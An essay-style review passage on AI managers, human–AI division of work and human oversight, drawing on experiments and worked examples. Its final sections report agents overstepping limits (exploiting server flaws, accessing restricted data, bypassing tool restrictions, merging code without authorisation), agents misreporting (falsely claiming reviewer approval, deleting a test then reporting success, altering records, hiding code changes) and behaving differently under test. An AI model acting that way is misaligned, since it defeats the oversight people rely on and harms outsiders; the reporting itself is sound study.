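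Experiments by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, give some reassurance about open orders of this kind. They are less reassuring about manipulation, because a manipulated worker may not realise there is anything to resist. A language-model manager could learn from thousands of messages that one clerk accepts overtime when it flatters her and another when it mentions redundancies. It would also control their shifts and ratings, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't.

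Human managers also flatter and threaten people, but seldom in writing. A firm could keep every message its AI manager sends and let workers' representatives search them for flattery and threats. It may not want to, however, since it may benefit from the manipulation. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, point out that people can tell an AI assistant how to carry out tasks such as hiring and setting pay, and so dictate the values it follows. De Stefano (2025) argues that algorithmic systems increase employers' powers while making them harder to scrutinise or contest. On both accounts, the risk often comes from the person instructing the AI manager.

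### The comparison with human bosses

Defenders of AI management can fairly compare it with the human managers it would replace, who have favourites, forget what they promised and discriminate, sometimes without knowing it. A firm can give an AI manager the same case twice with only the worker's name changed and see whether the decision changes. This test isn't reliable with a human manager, who would remember the first case.

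The test is useful only if someone runs it and acts on the result. A biased model can also harm more people than a biased supervisor, who manages only one team. The clerk can ask to leave that supervisor's team, but a model may manage every team in the firm, and her next employer may use the same model.

The critic Craig Gent would add that the comparison leaves out power. In *Meet Your New Robot Boss* (2024), he describes algorithmic management as making workplaces more authoritarian and exploitative. Phoebe Moore, a professor of management quoted by boundary 2 online, is more hopeful. She suggests that an experienced, self-motivated worker may not need a human boss, and that self-management software can increase workers' control over their jobs. But software that workers use to manage themselves is closer to a tool than to a boss, so Moore's argument supports having fewer managers more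 than having artificial ones.

How an agent compares with a human manager also depends on the function. An agent that draws up the rota may well be fairer than a supervisor who saves the best shifts for friends, and a clerk who gets a bad shift can swap it. But if the agent wrongly dismisses her, she needs someone who can give her the job back.

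## Do teams do better when people or AI divide the work?

An agent that hands out shifts fairly may still give the work to the wrong people. Dividing work is easier to test than most parts of a manager's job, because researchers can keep the people, machine and tasks the same and change only who assigns the tasks. The best-known experiments predate language-model agents and used scheduling software or programs that label images. Studies with language-model agents have begun to appear, but most only test related questions.

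### What a good division requires

Suppose the invoice office has 100 disputed bills, each with a right answer that comes out later. The AI would get 80 right on its own and the clerk 70. If the AI can tell which bills it is likely to get wrong, the office can do better by giving those to the clerk than by giving every bill to the AI.

Say it passes its 20 least certain bills to the clerk. It would have got 8 of these right, and she gets 13. The AI gets 72 of the other 80 right, so the team scores

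72 + 13 = 85.

Now let the clerk divide the work. She keeps the 20 bills she feels surest about, but her confidence is uninformative, so she might as well have picked them at random. She gets 70% of her 20 right and the AI gets 80% of its 80 right:

14 + 64 = 78.

She handles 20 bills either way and gets more of them right when she chooses them herself. The team still does worse, because the AI would have got 16 of those 20 right. What matters is the difference between the two on the bills that she handles:

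team's score = AI's score alone + (her right answers on her bills − the AI's right answers on the same bills).

The difference is +5 when the AI chooses and −2 when she does.

Neither direction of delegation is better in principle. If the clerk knew exactly which 70 bills she would get right, she could keep those and give the AI the other 30. If the AI got its usual 80% of those right, the team would score 94. If the AI could instead identify exactly the 20 it would get wrong and passed them to her, she would get 14 right, and the team would again score 94. The result depends on how well the person or AI delegating can judge their own limits, an ability researchers call metaknowledge.

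### A robot that assigns the tasks

The early experiments on robots did not depend on metaknowledge. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues set up a small Lego factory in a laboratory. Each participant worked with a wheeled robot and a human assistant to fetch and build eight kits of parts. The people could fetch or build, while the robot could only fetch. The team had two places to fetch from and two to build at, and had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

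Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements, in varying order: they assigned all the tasks, chose their own and left the rest to the robot, or let the robot assign everything. The robot's software sequenced the tasks in all three. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
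| The participant and the robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Most of the robot's advantage was in planning. Participants might have narrowed that advantage with practice, since each assigned the whole team's work only once. Assembly was also about 11% faster under the robot's plan than under the participant's.

Gombolay and colleagues, who first published the experiment in 2014, had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. They reported that participants would rather give control to the robot, even though nobody had shown them their times. One participant found comparing three workers' speeds "a headache". Others disagreed, including one who saw "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and some wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it.

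In a second experiment, also with 24 participants, a person took the robot's place and pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same software produced the schedule. Participants trusted this person more than others had trusted the robot, and felt more appreciated. When participants chose only their own tasks, those with a robot took on about 12% more work than the software would have given them, while those with a human partner took on about 11% less. The robot and the person fetched at the same speed, so speed can't explain the difference. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work takes, and do so more when their partner is a robot.

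This is good evidence that software can plan a small factory's work quickly and that people may not mind. But the researchers had timed everyone beforehand and given the software each worker's time for each task. The software then only had to search through possible schedules, which computers do well. A finance manager rarely knows how long a disputed bill will take a particular clerk, or whether the clerk will get it right.

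### An AI that passes on its doubtful cases

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested that harder kind of division with 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Their AI was an image classifier that scored how likely each of its answers was to be right. Of the 449 people they recruited online, 149 labelled every picture alone. Another 154, who knew the AI's overall accuracy, could press a button to hand it any picture.

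The remaining 146 also labelled every picture, and none of them received work from an AI. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the AI had delegated to each of them. They used the person's answer wherever the AI's score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the AI's answer everywhere else.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had an AI choose which pictures to give people to label. The AI also labelled pictures itself, and it used other people's past answers to predict whether a person would label each one correctly. It gave a picture to a person when it estimated that the person was more likely to label it correctly than it was. The 196 participants labelled 20 distorted pictures each.

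| Share of pictures labelled correctly | People alone | AI alone | People delegate to AI | AI delegates to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fügener and colleagues | 71.7% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Hemmer and colleagues | 67.1% | 75.8% | Not tested | 80.0% |

In both experiments, teams did better than the AI alone when the AI delegated. In the earlier experiment, people who could delegate did no better than the AI alone, and their small gain over people without help could be due to chance. A perfect division of the work would have scored 89.9%, so the AI's simple rule achieved more than three-quarters of the possible improvement over the AI's score alone. The rule also worked with weak partners, since only three of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone.

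The rule also held for harder pictures. When Fügener and colleagues lowered the pictures' resolution, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people's was 48%. If the AI had passed the pictures it was unsure about to people, its score would still have risen by nine points, although that figure assumes the best threshold for passing them on, which a firm would have to find by trial.

In the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI chose which pictures to hand over to people. People got about 84% of these right, and the AI would have got 60%. These figures and the team's score imply that the AI handed over only about 17% of the pictures. Participants who received the AI's selection were also more satisfied than those who received a random one, at about 3.6 against 3.35 on a five-point scale. It made no difference whether they knew that an AI had chosen the pictures.

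Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvements partly to self-efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can do the task. But they measured it after participants had labelled pictures that suited them, so the belief may be a result of doing well rather than a cause. The satisfaction result may show only that people like work they are good at. In an office, somebody also has to do the work that nobody is good at, and an AI that assigned all of it to one clerk would probably not increase her satisfaction.

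### Why people delegated badly

One possible explanation is that people dislike relying on algorithms. Fügener and colleagues tested this with another 453 people, who rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. Some delegated as they liked. Others received advice to hand over every picture they weren't fully certain about, and for the rest, the software handed over those pictures automatically. The share of pictures given to the AI rose from 13% to about 34%, so people were quite willing to follow the advice. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation, about what the AI achieves alone.

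People's confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. Those who could choose which pictures to delegate correctly labeled 87% of the pictures they kept when they felt certain, and 43% when they felt least certain. But this relationship came from the easier pictures. Among pictures that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, average confidence had no clear relation to difficulty.

The automatic group's result also shows that this kind of confidence helps a team very little. These people kept about two-thirds of the pictures, and the team beat the AI by half a percentage point, so they must have done less than one point better on those pictures than the AI would have. They could recognise an easy picture, but the AI presumably found most of the same pictures easy.

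Practice with feedback didn't help. In a further experiment with 289 people, half saw the AI's answer and the correct answer after every picture. They delegated 12.4% of the pictures, compared with 12.0% for the others, and were about as accurate. The practice lasted only an hour, though, and a clerk who has worked with the same suppliers for years may know her limits better. Fügener and colleagues doubt this, citing research that includes a finding that trained experts can have less metaknowledge than novices.

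*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who judge their own ability correctly can still divide work imperfectly, because they have to treat cases alike if they can't tell them apart. Suppose that 20 disputes look the same to the clerk, but 10 depend on market prices that only the AI can see. The AI would get 9 of those 10 right and 4 of the other 10, while the clerk would get 7 right in each group. She correctly judges that she is better on average, by 14 to 13, and keeps all 20. If she had given the AI the 10 that depend on market prices, they would have got 16 right between them.

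Greenwood and colleagues conclude that the best AI to delegate to may not be the most accurate one overall. In their example, travellers never use a booking agent for business trips, because it doesn't know their employers' rules. Its designer should therefore improve it for personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business ones. A firm that picks its agent by a general benchmark score could easily overlook the one that is best to delegate to.

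People can also misjudge the AI. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who think the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true figure is 65%, delegate too much. Workers who underrate the AI do too much themselves, so they avoid some bad delegation but lose some of the benefit. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI can also distort people's view of their own ability, because they judge it by work that the AI has improved. If so, a clerk may become worse at delegating the longer she works with a good agent. That argument is conceptual, and the feedback experiment was too short to test it.

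### Whether language models know their limits

In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, the classifier's confidence scores were unusually accurate. They implied that it would get about 77 of the 100 pictures right, and it got 77. A language-model agent halfway through a dispute has no equally simple measure of whether it is about to make a mistake.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested models with a game in which they could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. When models explained their choices, some adjusted their estimates of accuracy to fit the decision, and some made decisions that contradicted their own reasoning. An agent like this might explain convincingly why a clerk should handle a case, but then handle the case itself.

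Newer models choose better who should act when one side has a clear advantage. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) had four models choose whether to act first or involve a human partner, in a task where either the model or the human might have a shorter route to the goal. Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT 5.6 Sol always acted themselves when their route was shorter or the two were equal, and involved the human in 82.5% of first decisions when the human's was shorter. Command A+, a weaker model, shifted in the same direction but less sharply. These models responded sensibly to a difference in distance, which is easier to judge than a difference in skill. The two stronger ones also finished every task within ten turns whoever had the shorter route, so the experiment is better evidence of how they choose than of how much choosing well helps.

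### Delegation or escalation

In the image experiments, the AI "delegated" to people by passing them a case only when its confidence was low, much as a good subordinate escalates a problem. The researchers wrote the rule and set the threshold, so the experiments are not clear evidence for AI managers. Fügener and colleagues compare such an AI to an assistant who clears away distractions rather than a boss, although they accept that people lose some control.

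In the invoice office, the finance manager could tell the agent to pass on any dispute it is less than 70% certain about, and change that figure when the clerks have too much to do. She would keep authority over the division of work while the agent applied her rule to each bill. The experiments are evidence against having a person assign work case by case based on her own confidence. The results therefore fit the chain-of-command view at least as well as the view that AI should manage. They also fit shifting authority, since the rule is meant to send each case to whoever is likely to handle it better.

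The benefit of passing cases to people shrinks as AI improves. If the AI in the worked example got 98 bills right instead of 80, even a perfect partner could add only 2. Bad delegation would also do more harm, because a clerk who kept 20 bills at random and got 14 right would bring the team down to about 92. A firm might still want her to handle some disputes, to maintain her skills or because a supplier wants to talk to a person, but it couldn't claim accuracy as the reason.

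### Experiments with language-model agents

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes the largest experiment on people working alongside a language-model agent. Ju and Aral paired 2,234 people either with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Nobody was told which kind of partner they had, though about 95% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

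People working with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per person than people working in pairs, although a pair produced more in total than one person with an agent. Independent raters preferred the text from the teams with agents and the images from the human teams. The advertisements from the teams with agents were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them almost five million times, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well.

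People divided the work differently with an agent than with a human partner, though no one told them to. They left 58% of the text work to an agent, against 50% to a human partner, and made 62% fewer edits themselves. They also sent more instructions and suggestions and made less small talk. Among the teams with agents, those in which the person left more of the writing to the agent produced better text but no better images, and submitted fewer advertisements. These last results are correlations, so people who write badly may have delegated more.

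Ju and Aral randomised whether people worked with a person or an AI agent, but not who divided the work. Their results show that people readily treat an agent as a subordinate when nobody has given it a rank, but do not show whether the agent would have divided the work better. They also had no group of people working alone. Some of the 50% advantage may come from saving the time that two strangers spend agreeing on a picture, which a person working alone would also save.

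In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) varied how much the AI could do without approval. They had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could choose to play without the help on any turn.

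When asked which they would want again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the adviser 0.6. The delegate's advantage was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10), so the result is promising but not established.

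Zhu and colleagues suggest that this result comes from a "human filter": people weaken good proposals, and the delegate helps because they can't interfere. Players changed about 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' figures don't fit this neatly. Accepted trades that began with an AI-assisted offer were worth about the same with the adviser (3.2 points) as with the delegate (3.3 points). The difference was bigger for offers that people made unaided, which were worth 2.7 points in the adviser games and 3.1 in the delegate games. The researchers think the delegate's bolder offers improved the whole market, but they also warn that good bargainers may have chosen to play by hand. The model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second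 turn, which left people less time to consider an adviser's suggestion but didn't disadvantage those using a delegate.

In all three games, the person still decided on each turn whether to use the AI, so *Choose Your Agent* is about how much freedom an agent should have once someone has given it a job. On that question, it agrees with *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), which reports that across six clinical study settings, clinicians with an AI's help did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The strong preference for an adviser also makes the Lego result look less general, because people gave up control happily when the robot solved a tedious puzzle but much less happily when a machine would bargain for them.

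### What would settle the question

These experiments lasted minutes or a couple of hours, and the researchers could score nearly everything. They could check whether a picture showed a poodle, but nobody has an answer key for whether a firm should give way to a supplier it will need next year. The participants also had no careers at stake. Gombolay and colleagues point out that theirs were students and young professionals who did not risk losing their jobs to robots, and that factory workers might feel differently about handing over control, especially after years of doing so.

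The scores also count every mistake equally. An AI that hands over its 20 least certain bills might keep a £200,000 bill that it is confidently wrong about. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that longer tasks leave people fewer chances to intervene, so more depends on the first instructions. In the picture experiments, each case took seconds and had no effect on the next, whereas an agent that handles a dispute for a week can change the case before handing it over.

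A better test would take place in a real office and send each disputed bill, at random, through one of four arrangements. The clerk would choose who handles it, or the agent would, or the agent would apply a rule written by the manager, or chance would decide. The clerk and the agent would have the same information about each other's past results, which the picture experiments didn't ensure. To detect a difference between 80% and 85% of cases handled well, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of finding it, each arrangement needs about

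7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900 cases.

An office with 100 disputes a day could collect all 3,600 in about seven weeks. It would need more time and more clerks to be sure that the result didn't depend on a few individuals. Experienced staff could grade the outcomes without knowing who had handled each case.

To see how a case would have gone if someone else had handled it, the office could have the clerk and the agent each handle some of the same cases separately. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* points out that such repeats are expensive and proposes a way to choose which cases to repeat. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026) describes experiments in which people and AI direct the writing of software. It separates giving instructions from selecting among the results, and has a person do one while an AI does the other. An office could likewise separate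 choosing who handles a dispute from approving the settlement.

Measuring effects on skill and morale would require a different design, because a clerk who works under all four arrangements in one week can't show how a year under any one of them would affect her. The firm would have to assign whole teams to one arrangement for a year, test their members without AI at the beginning and end, and record who leaves. If the manager's rule did as well as the agent's own choices, the firm would gain no efficiency by letting the agent decide who does what.

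## Does human authority over AI subordinates hold in practice?

A rule that the finance manager writes for her agent keeps her in charge only if the agent follows it and she notices when something goes wrong. Her authority can fail because she stops using her right to check and overrule the agent, or because the agent crosses a limit before she can react. Researchers have studied human supervisors in controlled experiments. Most of the evidence about the agents comes from AI developers' own tests, records of real use and accidents.

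### Leading AI followers

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether people who lead other people well also lead AI agents well. Each of 249 leaders worked with six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers. The teams solved puzzles, such as working out why a machine had broken down. Every member had some clues that nobody else had, so the leader had to ask questions to collect them and then estimate how likely each possible answer was.

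Leaders' scores with the two kinds of team had a correlation of 0.67. Every score includes some luck, which makes two tests look less alike than the abilities behind them. Researchers usually correct for this with the tests' reliability, which is how closely each test would agree with a repeat of itself:

corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

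The corrected figure was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.88. It fell to 0.69 when the researchers controlled for leaders' own skill at the puzzles, general reasoning ability and typing speed. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but didn't write more words.

Leaders who expressed more positive feeling did better with people, but not with AI agents. Leaders' skill at reading emotions predicted their success with people (a correlation of 0.45) slightly better than their success with AI (0.37), though this difference could be due to chance.

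A firm that needs someone to brief its agents could therefore reasonably choose a manager who already gets good work out of clerks. It shouldn't rely on volunteers, because people who were keener to lead teams, whether of AIs or humans, also tended to be more overconfident. But the AI followers in this experiment only answered questions, and getting information out of a subordinate is a different skill from noticing that the subordinate has done bad work.

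### Checking an AI employee's work

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, studied the second skill. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. 31% of respondents said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on an organisation chart or on a "work chart" of people and AI. Agents were more common on the charts of large firms. The researchers recruited participants through a network of professional experts, so these percentages may not hold for firms in general.

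The paper's example of an AI employee is an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a manager must approve the payment before any money leaves the firm. Formally, the manager has full control of payments. The experiment tested how carefully managers use that kind of control.

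About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget reports. The researchers told one group of managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, and a second group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months. The third group heard the same about Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same across the three groups, so the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the label.

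In the full sample, the labels had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The table compares the "AI employee" label with the "AI tool" label. The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Firms with agents on the chart: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
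|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for extra review | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability given to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The large effects appeared among managers whose firms already list agents on their organization charts. Their accuracy score fell by 16%, and their requests for extra review rose by 44%. The "human employee" label produced no such pattern, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the effects.

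These results are less secure than a difference across the whole sample would be. If 23% of the 813 worked at such firms, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. The firms had also chosen to put agents on their org charts, and their managers tended to be more junior and to use AI more often. Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not explain the pattern, but something else about these firms might. They offer a plausible explanation, which is that managers whose firms really have AI employees may take ALEX-3 seriously, while others may treat it as a story. The finding needs to be replicated with many more managers from such firms.

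The managers also missed most of the errors, whichever label they saw. With about four minutes per document, those in the "AI tool" group caught only 41%. Calling AI a tool may remove one cause of careless checking, but hurried managers still can't be relied on to catch errors.

### Whether asking for extra review is buck-passing

When extra review was free, 98% of the "AI tool" group asked for it. The researchers therefore also offered a version with money at stake, shown in the table. In that version, managers who asked for extra review gained money if they had caught less than half the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them.

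Many managers had good reason to make the extra requests. Most managers caught fewer than half the errors, so the payment rule favoured asking. They may still have felt they were "kicking it down the road", as Wiles describes it in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. In the firms with agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label brought managers' requests closer to what their performance justified.

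A rough calculation shows what the requests could achieve. Suppose that a second reviewer catches 37% of whatever errors remain, as the subgroup's managers did with the "AI tool" label, and that managers are as likely to ask when they have missed a lot as when they have missed a little. With the "AI tool" label, the two stages together catch

0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49.

With the "AI employee" label, they catch

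0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49.

The extra reviews would almost exactly make up for the worse first check, but the firm would need 72 second reviews for every 100 sets of documents instead of 50. If the second reviewers also thought of the AI as an employee and caught only 30% of the errors they reviewed, the total share caught would fall to about 45%. So if colleagues check properly, the damage may be more in extra work for them than in extra errors.

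Many readers will know this study only from summaries that omit the null result. BCG, which employs several of the researchers, reports in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that more than 1,200 managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning the null result or the subgroup. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also describes the effects as if they applied to everyone. Rogelberg reports that the "AI employee" group worried more about AI replacing them, but the March 2026 version of the paper found no significant effect on job insecurity. In that version, the worry appears in the survey, among managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate.

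Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that differences across the full sample were insignificant. HCAMag, describing a July 2026 version of the paper subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, says the label "barely" mattered for most managers. HCAMag's main figures, 16% and 23%, are the same as in March.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible for a mistake and who can face consequences for it. One manager told them that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Another manager, whom Krass quotes, works with an agent called Kevin, and people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" after an error. The firm can't penalize Kevin, for example by withholding a bonus, so it can only change the software or hold a person to account.

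In the table, managers at firms with agents on their org charts gave the AI about 27% of the accountability when they thought an AI employee had drafted the documents. Across the whole sample, managers who thought they had used a tool still gave it 14%. The "AI employee" label may therefore increase the share of accountability that managers give to AI even when they see it as a tool.

People may also check an AI's work too little even when it is clear who is to blame. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models workers who spend their own effort on checking, while their employer judges them on results. Rational workers may then check less than the employer would like, and a tiny difference in checking skill can completely change what they do.

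A simplified version shows how. Suppose that checking a bill costs the clerk 2 points of effort, the agent gets 5% of bills wrong, and each mistake she lets through costs her 100 points' worth of trouble. If she would spot a share q of the mistakes, checking is worth her while when

0.05 × q × 100 > 2,

which means when q is above 0.4. A clerk who would spot 41% of mistakes checks every bill, and a colleague who would spot 39% checks none.

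If the firm then starts calling the agent an employee, the first clerk expects her share of the blame to fall by 18%, the same proportion as the drop from 51% to 42% in the experiment. She now loses 82 points for each missed mistake, so the threshold rises to about 0.49 and she stops checking too. The firm would have wanted both clerks to check, because it stands to lose far more from a wrong payment than she does.

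Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms name an accountable person for each agent, set minimum standards for reviewing important work, and ensure that extra review supplements careful checking instead of replacing it. In the example, naming the clerk would raise the penalty for a missed mistake back to 100 points, but it wouldn't make her better at spotting mistakes or give her more time. Whether she or the firm would be legally liable is a separate question.

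### Rank, appearance and blame

An older experiment varied a machine's rank directly. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, asked 292 students to collect parts for a company that made remote-control devices. Each student read out a list and took the parts from drawers, while a partner called Chip said where to find them and carried the bins. Written instructions introduced Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. The man who played the human Chip also secretly operated the robot and spoke for it, using the same script throughout.

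The task included problems, such as a drawer with too few parts of the right colour, so that the researchers could see whether students consulted the robot, Chip. The robot's rank made no significant difference to how much students relied on it. On a five-point scale, reliance was 4.51 when the robot was a subordinate, 4.60 when it was a peer and 4.41 when it was a supervisor. But when the robot was the supervisor, students blamed it more for errors (3.83 on a seven-point scale, against 3.13 for a subordinate) and gave it less credit for successes.

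Students felt most responsible for the work when the robot looked like a machine and ranked below them. Their ratings averaged 5.24 out of 7, compared with 4.62 when the subordinate robot had a face and clothes. Wiles and colleagues found a similar pattern, but only in a subgroup of people, who took more responsibility when their AI seemed more like equipment and less like a colleague.

But how responsible students felt had almost no correlation with how much they relied on Chip (−0.06). Even if a firm persuades its managers that they are responsible for an agent's work, it still has to find out whether they check that work.

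The robot's rank also existed only in the instructions. The supervisor robot didn't give orders or judge the students' work, and it had no more information than the subordinate one. Hinds and colleagues suggest that people may resent a supervisor that lacks the skill or authority to match its title. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected it wasn't acting on its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of titles than about what happens when a machine has real power over someone.

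### How many agents one person can check

All these experiments had people deal with one AI system or a small team, so they don't test the question about span of control that Tomašev and colleagues raise. The closest evidence is earlier BCG research on "AI brain fry", reported by Rogelberg, in which software engineers who used too many AI tools felt overwhelmed and made more mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because using several tools isn't quite the same as supervising agents that work while nobody is watching.

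The limit may be much lower than the number of questions agents ask would suggest. Suppose the finance manager has two hours a day to check work and spends four minutes on each document, as the managers in the experiment did, so she can check 30 documents a day. If an agent produces 100 a day and she checks a random sample, she sees 30% of them. If she catches 41% of the errors in those, she finds about 12% of the agent's errors. With ten agents, she sees 3% of the documents and finds about 1% of the errors.

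Checking the riskiest documents would work better than checking a random sample, and a few good checks may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of bills. With ten agents, though, she can only estimate how often they go wrong and decide whether to change their limits, rather than catch individual mistakes.

### Whether agents respect limits in tests

The most direct way to test a chain of command is to give an agent conflicting instructions from people of different rank and see whose it follows. In the invoice office, a clerk would ask for a payment that the manager had forbidden. The test should also include requests that the clerk is entitled to make, because otherwise an agent that refused everything she asked would get a perfect score. Some conflicts should come late in a long job, when the manager's instruction is hundreds of messages back.

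Recent work by AI developers mostly examines the related problem of how an agent behaves when a restriction or a person's wishes stand in its way. On its alignment blog, Anthropic presents cases in which models acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human co-worker. The models altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic wants concrete examples of such behaviour so that developers can measure it and build safeguards. The cases show that it can happen, but not how often it does in an ordinary office.

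In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it.

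Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test was meant to measure did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. If ordinary work is similar, a manager who tells her agent that she is measuring speed may make it less careful about her other instructions.

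The result is mildly reassuring about those six models, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on tests. A firm that tries out an agent before deploying it can't assume that the agent will behave the same way in real use, and may not know whether it will behave better or worse.

### Whether agents respect limits in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce avoided this problem by studying 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. Some sessions came from a public collection and the rest from Transluce's staff. Transluce used a language model with detailed rules to look for agents that weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission, and for agents that overstated their success.

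In the public collection, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of weakened review, and 1.8% included a severe case of overselling. A case was severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete.

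These are the failures that most directly undermine a human boss, because she relies on reviews and reports to know when to step in. A rate of 1.9% also adds up quickly. If a firm ran 50 such sessions a day, the chance of at least one severe case of weakened review on any given day would be

1 − 0.981⁵⁰ ≈ 0.62.

In Transluce's own sessions, however, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The tasks, models and users all differed between the two collections, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Perhaps people who study AI misbehaviour give clearer instructions, or perhaps their work gives agents less reason to take shortcuts. Either way, a firm can't assume that another organisation's rate will apply to its own agents.

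Other published figures look much lower, partly because they are counted differently. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and one session can contain hundreds. If each session had 200 completions and the rate were exactly 0.01%, about 2% of sessions would include at least one attempt. So the figures of "under 0.01%" and "around 2%" don't necessarily contradict each other, but they may not agree either, since they cover different models and behaviour and Anthropic's is an upper limit.

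A manager can't learn from this how often an agent stops to ask when it should. A low rate of violations could come from an agent with good judgement or from one that asks about everything.

### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what its model Claude did on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, accessed data that the owner had restricted, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

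Only some of these limits came from the people Claude was working for. Others came from the people who ran the websites, who were outside Claude's chain of command. An invoice agent could therefore do exactly what the finance manager wants and still access something it has no right to, such as a supplier's private price list. Either the manager's instructions need to cover the rights of people outside the firm, or the agent needs to respect those rights without being told to.

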